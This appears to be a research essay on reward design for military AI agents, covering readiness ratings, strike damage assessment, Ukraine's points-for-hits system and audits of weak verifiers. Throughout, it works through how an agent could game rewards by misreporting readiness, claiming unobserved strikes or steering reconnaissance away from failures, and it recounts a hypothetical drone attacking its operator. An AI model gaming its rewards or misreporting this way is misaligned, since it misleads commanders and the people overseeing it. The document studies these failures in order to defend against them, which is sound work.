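If the developer rewards the overall C-level, counting the doubtful vehicles as ready helps the agent only if equipment condition is limiting that rating. A unit at T-2 stays at C-2 however many vehicles it lists as ready, so the agent would gain more by reading the training records generously.

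An agent could also raise the rating without making a false statement. Air Force and Marine units calculate equipment condition from the items they possess, and the 2011 instruction does not count an item as possessed while another unit has it for repairs that last more than seven days. If the unit in the example sends three broken vehicles away for such repairs, it still has 87 serviceable vehicles, but now out of 97. That is 89.7%, which rounds to 90% and earns R-1. The share of required equipment on hand falls to 97%, which is still level 1.

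Mechanics can also take parts from one broken vehicle to fix another. This puts more vehicles on the road but makes the stripped vehicle harder to repair. The Pentagon has to tell Congress how widely units do this. An agent that recommended either step to reach R-1 might be reward hacking, but its report would match its records, so a check for misreports would not flag it.

An older U.S. Army regulation warned that the status report "is not a unit report card" and should not be used to compare commanders. Basing an agent's reward on the rating would mean using the report to grade the agent.

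Incentive payments to contractors raise a similar design problem. According to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), GAO recommended that the Pentagon rethink the incentives in its F-35 contracts, possibly by penalizing contractors that perform badly. It also recommended that the Pentagon keep reliable records of each incentive fee and why it was paid. A developer who rewards an agent for readiness would similarly need to record which reports earned a reward and on what evidence.

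### When a low rating pays

Some units benefit from looking less ready than they are. 10 U.S.C. § 10102a requires the Army's rating system to identify shortfalls that need more resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness* reported that the Pentagon had made readiness problems a central argument for larger budgets. An older U.S. Army regulation told commanders to "neither mask nor exaggerate readiness deficiencies," which suggests the Army considered both possible. None of these sources shows that units deliberately report low ratings to get more money.

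Suppose a headquarters sends spare parts first to units below R-1, and a developer gives a supply agent a reward of 1 whenever its unit qualifies for that priority. With 89 vehicles known to be serviceable and three doubtful, an accurate report puts the unit at R-1 seven times in eight, so accurate reporting earns an average reward of 0.125. An agent that always lists the doubtful vehicles as broken keeps the unit at R-2 and earns 1 every time. The gain from misreporting is again 0.875, but here the agent understates readiness instead of overstating it.

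A developer can't correct for the incentive by assuming that reports are too optimistic and subtracting a few points, because the direction of the error depends on which ratings earn reward. The same agent might overstate readiness when its unit needs a high rating before a deployment, and understate it when the unit needs a low rating to get parts from headquarters. The total number of ready vehicles could then look right on average while many individual reports were wrong.

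### What an outsider can check

A developer could avoid much of this by basing the reward on evidence that neither the agent nor the unit controls. Some parts of the rating have more such evidence than others.

| Part of the rating | Evidence an outsider could use | What still requires judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Personnel, medical and qualification records | Whether a qualified person can do the job well |
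| Equipment on hand | Property records and physical counts | Whether an older item is an adequate substitute |
| Equipment condition | Parts orders, repair records, vehicle sensors, inspections | Whether a fault makes the item unfit for its mission |
| Training | Attendance, scores, exercise recordings | Whether the training was realistic and is still fresh |
| Mission assessment | Results of exercises run by another unit | How to weigh experience, threats and shortages |

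Equipment condition offers some of the best cross-checks. If a unit lists a vehicle as ready but has an urgent order open for its transmission, one of the two records probably needs correcting. A sensor log that shows no engine use for two months is a good reason to inspect a vehicle, though it doesn't prove that the vehicle is broken. These checks work only if the records come from a source other than the agent that drafts the readiness report. If the same agent also writes the fault list and orders the parts, it can make all three agree.

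Physical inspections are harder to influence, especially when they are unannounced. In the Bradley case, inspectors found the faults after the brigade had turned in its vehicles, too late to help the unit that was due to use them. A surprise inspection of even a few vehicles during the deployment might have revealed the problem sooner. The 2011 instruction requires quarterly audits of parts of the readiness data, but it makes organizations responsible for auditing the data they report.

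Training records probably call for more caution. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College argued that the Army gave officers more mandatory tasks than they had time for, and that many officers routinely certified work they had not fully done. Their evidence came largely from discussions with officers, so it can't show how common the practice was, and it is more than a decade old. But where the practice continues, exercise recordings or a test by another unit would be better evidence than a completed form.

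The mission assessment is the weakest candidate for a reward, because two competent commanders could rate the same unit differently. A developer could still use parts of it, such as whether a crew hit its targets in a scored exercise, without rewarding the agent for the commander's overall verdict.

Even checkable data may be hard to get. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a Pentagon audit which found that the F-35 program relied on logistics systems controlled by contractors and had no effective way to validate the contractors' performance claims. A developer who based a reward on data from those systems would have no effective way to validate it either. Researchers outside the government can check even less, because the Air Force has stopped publishing its aircraft's mission-capable rates, according to Aviation Week's *Watchdog Report Details KC-135, KC-46 Readiness Issues* (2026).

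## Mission completion and target damage as training signals

A readiness rating describes what a unit should be able to do, but a developer might prefer to reward an agent for what it achieved, such as completing a resupply run or destroying a radar. Whether that reward is reliable depends on who decides that the mission succeeded, and on what evidence. In a simulator, the developer can score the outcome without the agent's report, but after a real strike that report may be the only evidence. No public source describes a defense agent trained on field results, so any conclusion about such training is an inference from how people judge missions today.

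### Who decides that a mission succeeded

A simulator can settle the question from its own records. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues from Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory trained an agent to command an armored force in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In one scenario, written by Army experts, the force has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat the defenders. The agent gains 10 points for each of its units that crosses and 10 for each enemy unit it destroys. It loses 10 for each unit that retreats across the riverbed and 10 for each unit it loses.

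This agent writes no text, so it can't earn points with words. It chooses an action and an area of the map for each group of units, and the game calculates the score. It also gains nothing by moving a unit back and forth across the riverbed, since the points cancel out. But the score may leave out things a commander cares about. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost earns 10 points in total, while a unit that stays behind and survives earns none. Training could therefore favor heavier losses than a commander would accept.

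In a well-known story from May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defense sites and attacked its own operator, who sometimes forbade a strike. Hamilton later said he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a test, so it is not evidence of how an agent would respond to that reward.

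An analyst scores a plan before anyone carries it out, so the score measures how convincing the plan looks. A planning agent could write that a route is clear when its records show only that nobody has reported a problem there. It could leave out an open repair order on one of the trucks, or present its preferred option beside two poor ones. Running the plan in a simulator helps only if the simulator doesn't just reuse the agent's assumptions. Smack Technologies may avoid this problem because its experts correct the simulated battles, but the company hasn't said what determines the reward.

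An operator who confirms completion can at least ask what happened, but a busy one may read only the agent's summary. The agent could attach the two delivery receipts and omit the driver's message about the bridge, or it could close the task as "orders issued" instead of "supplies delivered." Some software might also treat a mission as confirmed if the operator doesn't respond within a day. If operators object in time to only 30 of 100 failed missions, the agent would still be rewarded for falsely claiming success in the other 70. Operators may also have reason to confirm missions if their superiors judge them by the number completed.

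After a real strike, analysts can assess the damage using intercepted signals and images from drones, aircraft and satellites. An agent that helped to run the strike might write the first account they read. It might also recommend where to send the reconnaissance drone next, which would give it some control over which results anyone sees. The name it records for the target can also affect whether the strike counts as a success. If the aim was to destroy a radar inside a warehouse but the agent recorded the target as "warehouse," a hole in the roof could be enough.

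### Battle damage assessment as a label

Battle damage assessment is the estimate of what a strike did to its target. US doctrine divides it into three stages, and their findings can differ for the same strike. The table shows a hypothetical example for a strike on an air-defense radar.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | What did the weapon break? | Weapon video, drone or satellite images | The antenna is destroyed |
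| Functional damage | Can the target still do its job? | Radio emissions, signs of repair | The radar is off the air |
| Target system | Can the enemy's wider system still do its job? | Assessments of many targets together | A neighboring radar covers the gap |

A developer who used the physical or functional stage as the reward would give this strike a 1, while one who used the target-system stage would give it a 0. Both labels are correct, but the agent would learn different things from them. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026), a five-day class, teaches US staff the official method for this kind of assessment. The method is meant to inform commanders, for example about whether to strike again, so it would need adapting before it could supply training rewards.

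The stages also take different amounts of time. A drone overhead may show physical damage within minutes, but someone has to keep watching to learn whether the radar comes back on. Judging the whole air-defense network can take longer still. Developers who want rewards quickly would therefore tend to base them on physical damage. That would favor an agent that leaves a visible crater over one that cuts the radar's power supply, even if both put the radar out of action.

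Waiting for better evidence creates other problems. The enemy may repair the radar before a satellite passes, or another unit may strike it again, so nobody can tell which strike did the damage. Smoke, cloud and camouflage hide some results, and a strike deep in enemy territory may have no witnesses. Timely and accurate assessments have been difficult to get since the First World War, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2025).

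### One hundred strikes

Imagine 100 strikes, of which 60 destroy the target. Imagery is available for 50 of them and shows 30 targets destroyed and 20 not. The other 50 strikes also include 30 successes and 20 failures, but there is no imagery of them, so credit depends on the agent's report. An agent that reports accurately gets credit for 30 + 30 = 60 destroyed targets. An agent that reports every unobserved target as destroyed gets credit for 30 + 50 = 80, although it also destroyed only 60.

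The figure of 60 depends on the accurate agent having some evidence of its own, such as the last seconds of video from the weapon. Without such evidence, the accurate report is "unconfirmed." If unconfirmed strikes earn nothing, the accurate agent gets credit for only 30, and the gap between the two agents grows from 20 to 50.

A developer could stop relying on the reports, but each way of doing so creates a new incentive.

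| Treatment of unobserved strikes | Accurate agent | Agent that claims them all | How an agent could raise its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | Claim success when no camera is watching |
| Drop the strike | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | Keep failures out of view |
| Count it as a failure | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | Choose targets that cameras can see |

Dropping the unobserved strikes gives both agents a score of 60%, which is also the true success rate. But suppose an agent can influence where the reconnaissance drone flies, and early loss of a weapon's signal gives it a good idea of which strikes failed. Without writing anything false, it could raise its score to 75% (30 of 40) by steering the drone away from ten of the 20 failures that imagery would have shown, or to 100% by steering it away from all 20.

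The 60% figure is also correct only because observed and unobserved strikes succeed equally often in this example. In a real campaign, reconnaissance drones might survive mostly over lightly defended areas, where strikes are more likely to succeed. The success rate among observed strikes would then be higher than the overall rate, even if no agent tried to influence what was observed.

Counting unobserved strikes as failures removes the reward for false claims about them, but a successful strike out of camera range also gets no reward. Ukraine has applied a rule much like this to human crews since 2024.

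### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus program, also called ePoints, military units earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. This is a mission-success signal with a large reward and an outside verifier, though it rewards soldiers rather than AI agents. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), an opinion article that quotes several of these soldiers, dates the pilot to August 2024.

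By April 2026, about 95% of Ukraine's drone units were using the program, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Units had ordered about 14 billion hryvnia worth of equipment that year, in addition to their regular supplies. By November, National Guard units alone had accumulated more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That is about $115 a point, so the 12 points awarded for a confirmed infantry casualty in 2025 would buy roughly $1,400 of equipment.

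Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Typically, one comes from the attack drone as it approaches, and the other from a second drone that films the result. Units upload the videos to DELTA, the armed forces' battle management software, and specialists at Brave1, a government defense-technology program, check them. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, notes that a "hit" means only that the drone struck its target, not that the target was destroyed. The official count of hits therefore doesn't fully measure even physical damage.

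The number of hits grew from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, or about 8,300 a day. If reviewers spent five minutes on each October hit, they would need about 690 hours every day. The growth isn't evidence that false claims have increased, since more drones and more participating units could explain it, but at this volume it would take a great deal of labor for people to check every result in a large training run.

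### Disputes over what counts

In December 2024, one brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units. Neighboring units doubted the result, and the journalist Yurii Butusov investigated. Butusov's *Destruction rating* describes a database that listed some kills several times. The database also listed eight soldiers as killed although the video showed otherwise, and an armored vehicle as destroyed although nothing had hit it. After a review, officials deducted 300 points.

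Butusov treats these as checking errors, not proven fraud, and says the brigade did fight very effectively. Oversight had also weakened that month because it was unclear who ran the verification team. Neighboring units noticed the problem because they had fought in the same area, knew what had happened there, and were competing for the same drones. Officials then let adjacent units cross-check strike reports. But this also led units to compete for targets, because they could see each other's results.

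The problem persisted in the spring of 2026. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said verifiers had rejected 40 of every 100 targets that some units submitted in April, according to dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*. His command created an audit group that works at command posts, checks material before it reaches the verifiers, and can require a pilot to fly another reconnaissance mission to confirm a result.

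Some of the 40% of claims that were rejected may have been genuine hits with poor video, so the rejection rate can't be read as the share of claims that were false. It also doesn't show how well the verifiers work, because nobody knows how many false claims they accepted. A developer would need that number to work out whether making false claims is advantageous.

The system also misses real successes. Brovdi estimated that about 20% of hits go unconfirmed, for example when a drone destroys a building with soldiers inside and no camera can show their deaths. If the same share of the 60 successful strikes in the earlier example went unconfirmed, 12 of them would earn nothing.

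A video that circulated on Russian channels alleged more serious fraud, claiming that Ukrainian soldiers were uploading old or AI-generated strike footage to DELTA. It posed as the work of Ukrainian journalists, but Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* identifies it as a fabrication. The evidence from Butusov and Brovdi is more credible because both support the points system and had no obvious reason to discredit it.

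### How the points change what units do

Points can change what crews do even when their reports are truthful. When the program began, an infantryman was worth 3 points and an armored vehicle far more. Shevko reports that some crews chased vehicles while infantry came dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. Commanders raised the value of an infantryman to 6 points and later to as much as 12. In Shevko's June 2025 account, a tank was worth 40 points. By August, a tank was worth 8 and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

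Officials have since made the point values secret but continue to announce changes. They doubled the reward for infantry in the autumn of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2026, they let Ukraine's snipers, mobile air-defense teams and army aviation earn points too, the news agency UNN reports. The same year, they set the reward for eliminating a Russian drone operator at twice that for an ordinary infantryman, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. Under the latest change, on December 4, 2026, short-range air-defense units will earn five times as much for a verified hit on a jet-powered drone as for one on an ordinary Shahed-type drone, according to Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*.

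Units seem to respond to larger rewards. The Independent reported that drone units in the program killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in the previous October, after the government raised the reward. But Russia was also sending more small groups of infantry forward, and drone units had grown. Units may also have filmed and submitted more of the casualties they were already causing. A developer who saw an agent's score double after a change in the reward would have to consider the same kinds of explanations.

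Some soldiers think the incentives still favor the wrong targets. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in a Ukrainian drone brigade, argued in 2026 that pilots prefer to strike infantry because those strikes look good on video and in statistics, while Russian supply lines go unhit. Brovdi replied that the real problem is a lack of resources, Gusiev reports in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. Both could be right, since a crew with few long-range drones has good reason to attack nearby targets.

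Crews lose more credit under the video rule when they strike at long range. A soldier from one drone regiment told Shevko that his unit flew missions 10 to 15 kilometers behind Russian lines, but the ones it could not confirm did not count. The Defense Ministry has planned to adjust points for the range of a strike, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. If crews can confirm 80% of nearby hits but only 40% of distant ones, a distant hit must earn twice as many points to bring the same average reward. But doubling the points also doubles what a crew gains when a false claim is accepted.

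The points also affected cooperation between units. Shevko reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbors or moved drones away from quiet sectors, where there were fewer points to earn. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames selfish commanders and says they are a minority. He describes two units that destroyed three vehicles together and whose commanders each insisted that the other take the credit.

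Soldiers answer to their comrades and can face punishment for lying, and many would help a neighboring unit even if it lowered their own score. A defense agent might have no similar restraint unless it learned one in training. Ukrainian officials have also been able to watch how crews respond and revise the points every few months. During reinforcement learning, an agent could make thousands of attempts before a developer noticed that a target earned too many points.

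### Battlefield video as training data

Ukraine already uses the footage to train AI, but public sources do not show that it uses the footage to reward agents. Avengers Labs, a training platform from the developers of DELTA, holds about 5 million labeled battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. The Defense Ministry opened the platform to Ukrainian defense companies in August 2026, according to UNN's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026). The ministry says a detection system trained on these images finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and analyzes more than 100,000 video streams a month. Britain and Denmark have also arranged access.

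These labels identify what an image shows, such as a tank or an artillery piece, but not whether an attack worked. A labeling mistake could teach the model to confuse two vehicles, but it would not teach an agent to claim a kill. The choice of footage might still affect the model. If crews film the targets that earn the most points, the collection will contain fewer examples of other targets, such as supply depots far behind the front.

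Combining the videos with the verifiers' decisions would produce something much closer to a mission-success signal. Each record could contain the plan, the crew's claim, the evidence and the decision. A developer could train a model to predict which claims the verifiers will accept and use its predictions as a reward. An agent trained on that reward would learn what convinces the verifiers, along with any mistakes they regularly make. No public source says that Ukraine has done this.

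### From the simulator to the field

Simulators give developers an almost unlimited number of true results. In the Naval Postgraduate School dissertation *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) compared combat agents by their average scores over 100,000 simulated games. But a simulator contains only the enemy its designers imagined, so developers would probably want to fine-tune a deployed agent on real missions, where the reward would come partly from the agent's own reports.

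Even a small number of field missions could affect how the agent reports. Suppose a developer trains it on 10,000 simulated attempts and then on the 100 strikes in the earlier example. The simulator's rewards don't depend on the agent's reports, but the 50 unobserved strikes give it a reason to claim success. Fifty examples might change little in a single round of training, but a deployed agent would keep producing more of them.

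Real missions also happen only once, so developers can't compare eight attempts at the same strike as they could in a simulator. They could instead keep the runs that count as successes and fine-tune the model to imitate them. For the agent that claims every unobserved target, 80 of the 100 runs would pass this filter, and 20 of those would contain a false report. For the accurate agent, 60 runs would pass and none would contain a false report. The filter would therefore tend to preserve whatever reporting habits the agent learned in earlier training.

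An enemy can interfere with the evidence as well. Dabholkar and colleagues made small changes to the information their trained agent received, as an attacker might by breaking into battlefield sensors, and found that the agent was highly vulnerable. Fully trained agents appeared less resistant than partly trained ones. In these experiments, the game still held the true state of the battle. In the field, a good decoy could fool both the agent and the analyst who grades it. The agent would then be rewarded for a false report, but the report would not be a misreport because it matched the agent's own records.

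A cautious developer could use field results only to make the simulator more realistic, not to reward the agent. This removes the direct incentive to overclaim, but false reports could still do harm. If the developer believed the agent that claimed 80 successes, the simulator would give each weapon an 80% chance of destroying its target instead of 60%. Assuming each weapon hits or misses independently, an agent trained in that simulator would learn that two weapons destroy a target 96% of the time. The real figure would be 84%, and a commander who wanted at least 90% would need three weapons.

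## Auditing reports against independent evidence during training

A developer who can't check every result thoroughly can still audit some of them. A weak verifier, which takes little effort to run but can be fooled, grades every attempt. The developer then audits some of the attempts that passed, using a strong verifier that takes more effort but is treated as reliable. For the resupply run, the weak verifier could be a language model that reads the agent's report, and an audit could be a radio call to each position to ask what arrived. The developer has to choose which attempts to audit and what reward to give when an audit exposes a false success. Depending on these choices, audits in experiments on coding models either nearly eliminated reward hacking or hardly reduced it.

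### Why the weak verifier's scores are not enough

Analyzing the weak verifier's scores more carefully might seem like a way to avoid audits. But Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that no method using only those scores and the rest of the training record can guarantee fewer false successes without sacrificing true ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automated checks supply the reward.)

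Suppose a grader accepts resupply reports that cite either a signed receipt or a tracker position at the destination. The receipts may be genuine and the trackers faulty, or the trackers may work and clerks may be signing receipts in advance. The grader gives all these reports a 1 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from its scores which is true, no matter how many it collects. Discouraging reports that cite trackers would remove false claims if the trackers are faulty, but true ones if the clerks are signing early.

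The proof rules out a guarantee, but some methods may still work on some tasks. A developer who knows that a loaded truck can't cover 60 kilometers in ten minutes can reject some reports without an audit. Audits add this kind of information directly, because each one shows whether a particular accepted report was true.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the weak verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to make the false ones less likely.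 They adjusted each update so that it did not slow the rise in acceptance. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing every accepted answer raised it to 97.2%.

The analysis assumes that audits are accurate and that the weak verifier never rejects a correct answer. Military graders will often violate the second assumption. Ukraine's video reviewers, for example, reject real hits that no camera can show.

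### What a caught false success should earn

Giving a caught false success the same reward as any other failure can be too weak a penalty. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose a pass receives a reward of *a* = 1 and a failure receives *b* = 0. Eight attempts at a resupply run all fail, but two of the reports claim success and the weak verifier accepts them. Each attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group average) then depends on the reward given to the two false claims.

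| Treatment of the two false claims | Reward for each | Advantage of each false claim | Advantage of each honest failure report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Audit, failure reward *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit, reversed penalty 2*b* − *a* | −1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

When a caught claim earns *b*, all eight attempts get the same reward, so training no longer favors the false claims but doesn't discourage them either. The reversed penalty is as far below *b* as *a* is above it, which turns the push toward false claims into an equally strong push away from them. Li and colleagues prove that this reversal is exact when every pass in the group is false and every other attempt earns *b*.

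The penalty also helps in groups that contain real successes. The earlier example had two deliveries, two false claims and four honest failure reports. If the audit catches both false claims and they earn 0, training discourages them and the honest reports equally, as it did when the reward came from the simulator's records. If they earn −1 instead, the deliveries have an advantage of +1, the false claims −1 and the honest reports 0.

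In the programming task Li and colleagues used, a program that passed its tests earned 3.5 and one that compiled but failed them earned 0.5. The reversed penalty was therefore 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5.

### Which attempts to audit first

Li and colleagues start with the groups in which the fewest attempts passed. A false success that stands alone among failures is far above the group average, so training reinforces it strongly. One that sits among many other passes is close to the average and gains little. If a group has *K* attempts, of which *k* pass and the rest earn *b*, the advantage of an unaudited pass under standard GRPO is

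√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*Kk*)).

| Attempts that passed, out of 16 | Advantage of each unaudited pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 |

An audit takes the same effort in any group, so the developer usually gets the most correction per audit where passes are rare. The developer audits every pass in each group, starting with the groups that have the fewest, until the audits reach a set fraction of all passes. If only one of 16 simulated convoys reports getting through a blocked valley, the developer checks that report early. If the convoy did get through, it keeps its full reward.

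Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks in a single training step of any method that audits whole groups, chooses them only by their number of passes and gives every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that the value of an audit never rises with the number of passes. This assumption may fail if most hacks are in groups where nearly everything passes.

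### Results on programming problems

The main experiment used LeetCode programming problems in a setup from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The weak verifier ran a test function that the model had written, so the model could pass by writing an easy one. The strong verifier ran the problem's real tests. Li and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model that already hacked in about 24% of attempts. They trained it for 40 more steps with an audit budget of a third of the passes and the reversed penalty for caught hacks.

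| Audit method | Attempts that were hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53% |
| Single attempts chosen at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

Each audited method had three runs. The method that prioritized groups with the fewest passes suppressed hacking within about ten steps in all three of its runs, and it needed about half as many audits as the random methods. As hacking disappeared, fewer attempts passed, so the audit budget shrank.

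The payoff condition from earlier helps explain why random audits failed. If a third of passes are audited at random, a hack earns 3.5 when it isn't audited and −2.5 when it is, for an average of 1.5. An honest failure earns only 0.5. With the reversed penalty, random audits would have to cover half of the passes before a hack no longer earned more on average than an honest failure, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Auditing the groups with few passes first makes detection certain where a hack would gain the most.

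At each step, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes. This order did not help without the reversed penalty. When caught hacks received only the failure reward, 46% of late attempts were still hacks, compared with 0.04% with the penalty.

Audits must also cover a minimum share of the passes. Auditing a fifth was enough in both runs at that rate, but auditing a tenth left hacking at 40% and 45%. A much larger penalty of −11.5 at the lower rate suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before it returned. A developer could check for such failures before a long run. Li and colleagues calculated whether the total advantage left on hacks would be positive or negative at the start of training, and the sign correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs.

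Random audits can also work if the developer strengthens each correction to make up for the attempts that nobody checked. Li and colleagues tried two such methods on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Both reduced hacking, but the models' solve rates on new problems were about 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the fewest-passes-first method. The researchers attribute the loss to the extra randomness in the updates and to how the audits were spread across groups. The fewest-passes-first method came within about two points of the results from auditing every pass, with 28% as many audits.

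### From programs to missions

These experiments trained two small models on coding and puzzle tasks, none of which involved reporting on a mission, for 40 steps that began after hacking had emerged. They don't show whether hacking would return later or whether a much larger model would find new ways to pass. The strong verifier was easy to run in both tasks, and Li and colleagues assumed that it was reliable and that its errors did not depend on what the model did.

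The method also needs several attempts at the same task, but a real strike happens only once. A developer might group similar missions, such as all the supply runs along one road in a week, though nobody appears to have tested this. Attempts are easy to repeat in a simulator, but there the developer can usually compute the true result of each one and doesn't need audits. The method is probably best suited to staff exercises that an agent can repeat many times but only experienced officers can judge well. A model could grade every plan, and the officers could examine the few that receive passing grades on the hardest problems.

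Because the auditors look only at attempts that passed, they would miss any unit that was ready but reported as unready. If a low rating earns reward, as it might for a supply agent seeking priority for spare parts, the developer would have to audit the low ratings instead.

### Military sources of independent evidence

An audit is independent only if the agent cannot collect, select or label the evidence. Armed forces already have several sources of evidence, created for other purposes, that could meet this condition.

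An intelligence cell that did not plan the strike can study satellite or drone images of the target. The 1991 Gulf War shows why this matters. In GAO's 1996 summary, *Operation Desert Storm*, pilots said they sometimes could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it was already destroyed. GAO's fuller 1997 evaluation, also called *Operation Desert Storm*, found that damage to several major groups of targets was more limited than the Pentagon had told Congress.

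Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reports that classified internal reviews put the F-117 stealth fighter's success rate at 60%, not the 90% originally claimed. The Army also lowered its claimed success rate for the Patriot missile in Saudi Arabia from more than 80% to 70%, after MIT professor Ted Postol pointed out that television footage showed some claimed hits were misses. If the two F-117 figures described the same 100 attacks, a weak verifier that accepted the original claims would have passed 90 of them as successes, 30 of them wrongly.

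A separate cell can also be wrong. Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025), an opinion article about the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, accuses the Defense Intelligence Agency of using overhead imagery to judge blast effects that the agency doesn't understand. The article openly sides with the pilots and doesn't settle how much damage the strikes did, but an overhead photograph may indeed reveal little about a bunker inside a mountain. If an agent received the reversed penalty whenever the cell underestimated its results, it might learn to avoid buried targets or to report success as failure.

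On an instrumented training range, sensors can record where each vehicle went and which simulated shots hit, so a developer could compare an agent's exercise report with those records within hours. Pentagon tests of AI systems might use such ranges. DoD (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers continuous testing, adversarial testing and "cognitive instrumentation." These documents cover testing, not training rewards, but a developer could use the same measurements for both. The main weakness of this approach is that an exercise can differ from a war, so an agent that reports accurately on the range might not do so under jamming or when half the sensors are gone.

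**Physical inspections by outsiders.** An outside inspector who opens the engine compartment doesn't depend on the unit's records. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey inspects the material condition of ships every three years, and the schedule in INSURV (2022) begins well before inspection day. Inspections every three years are far too infrequent for most training, and the notice gives a crew time to prepare. Surprise inspections of a few items, like those suggested earlier for readiness ratings, would suit training better.

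### Cost and delay

Even a modest audit rate can require many people. Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes for 2025, according to Army Technology (2026). The lowest audit rate that worked with the basic reversed penalty on the programming problems was a fifth. At that rate, Ukraine's strikes would require about 164,000 audits a year, or 450 a day. If each audit took an analyst an hour, the work would occupy 56 analysts for eight hours a day, every day of the year. A training run that used a smaller set of missions would need fewer audits, but military analysts who can judge strike damage also have other work.

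Developers could reduce the work of auditing by reusing the findings from each audit. *TestJack* (2026) describes a way to audit AI agents' solutions to coding tasks. An audit of one solution produces a test that exposes its flaw, and the system then runs that test on every other solution to the same task. Running the test takes little work compared with finding it. Similarly, if an inspector discovered that an agent had filed a delivery receipt before the truck left the depot, a program could search every other report for receipts with impossible times. This would catch repeats of a known trick, but finding other tricks would still require new audits.

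Delay is another problem. In the coding experiments, the strong verifier returned its result before the next training update, but a satellite image or ground inspection might take days. If training continued, it could reinforce a false success many times before the correction arrived. The developer could instead hold each batch of attempts until the evidence came in, but this would slow training.

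A developer can also lose access to evidence. The US government has asked private satellite companies to restrict imagery of the Middle East out of concern that Iran could use it to target US troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The US military has its own satellites, so restrictions would mainly affect outside researchers and companies that rely on commercial images to check a system's results.

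### Deception and the agent's own sensors

Decoys can fool analysts as well as agents. Occasional random mistakes by analysts may do little harm to training, but if a mistake recurs under the same conditions, the agent can learn from it. If analysts always count a burning decoy as a destroyed launcher, training will favor attacks on targets that burn like decoys, even if the agent never learns why those attacks receive more reward.

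Wong and colleagues found evidence for this difference on the programming problems. Simulated monitors that gave the wrong answer at random in 10% or 30% of cases suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The real monitors' errors followed a pattern, which the model learned to exploit. This suggests that a military developer could do better with several kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses, such as images, intercepted signals and ground reports, than with one source that has a slightly lower average error rate.

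Evidence from the agent's own sensors is harder to trust. During the Gulf War, US air commanders began using cockpit videotape to assess bomb damage, according to *Airpower Against Army* by Andrews. Such video arrives quickly and is often useful, but it comes from the attacker, who can influence what it shows. The agent in the earlier example could do the same by steering the reconnaissance drone.

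People have also started to alter footage with AI. The Insider reports that analysts at GeoConfirmed, a project that verifies war footage, found that someone had added a Russian soldier with a flag to real reconnaissance-drone video to show the capture of a Ukrainian settlement. The soldier vanishes for no visible reason. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* suggests that some Russian units may be using altered material to convince their own leadership that they met deadlines. If so, those units have the same incentive as an agent that earns reward when a mission looks complete.

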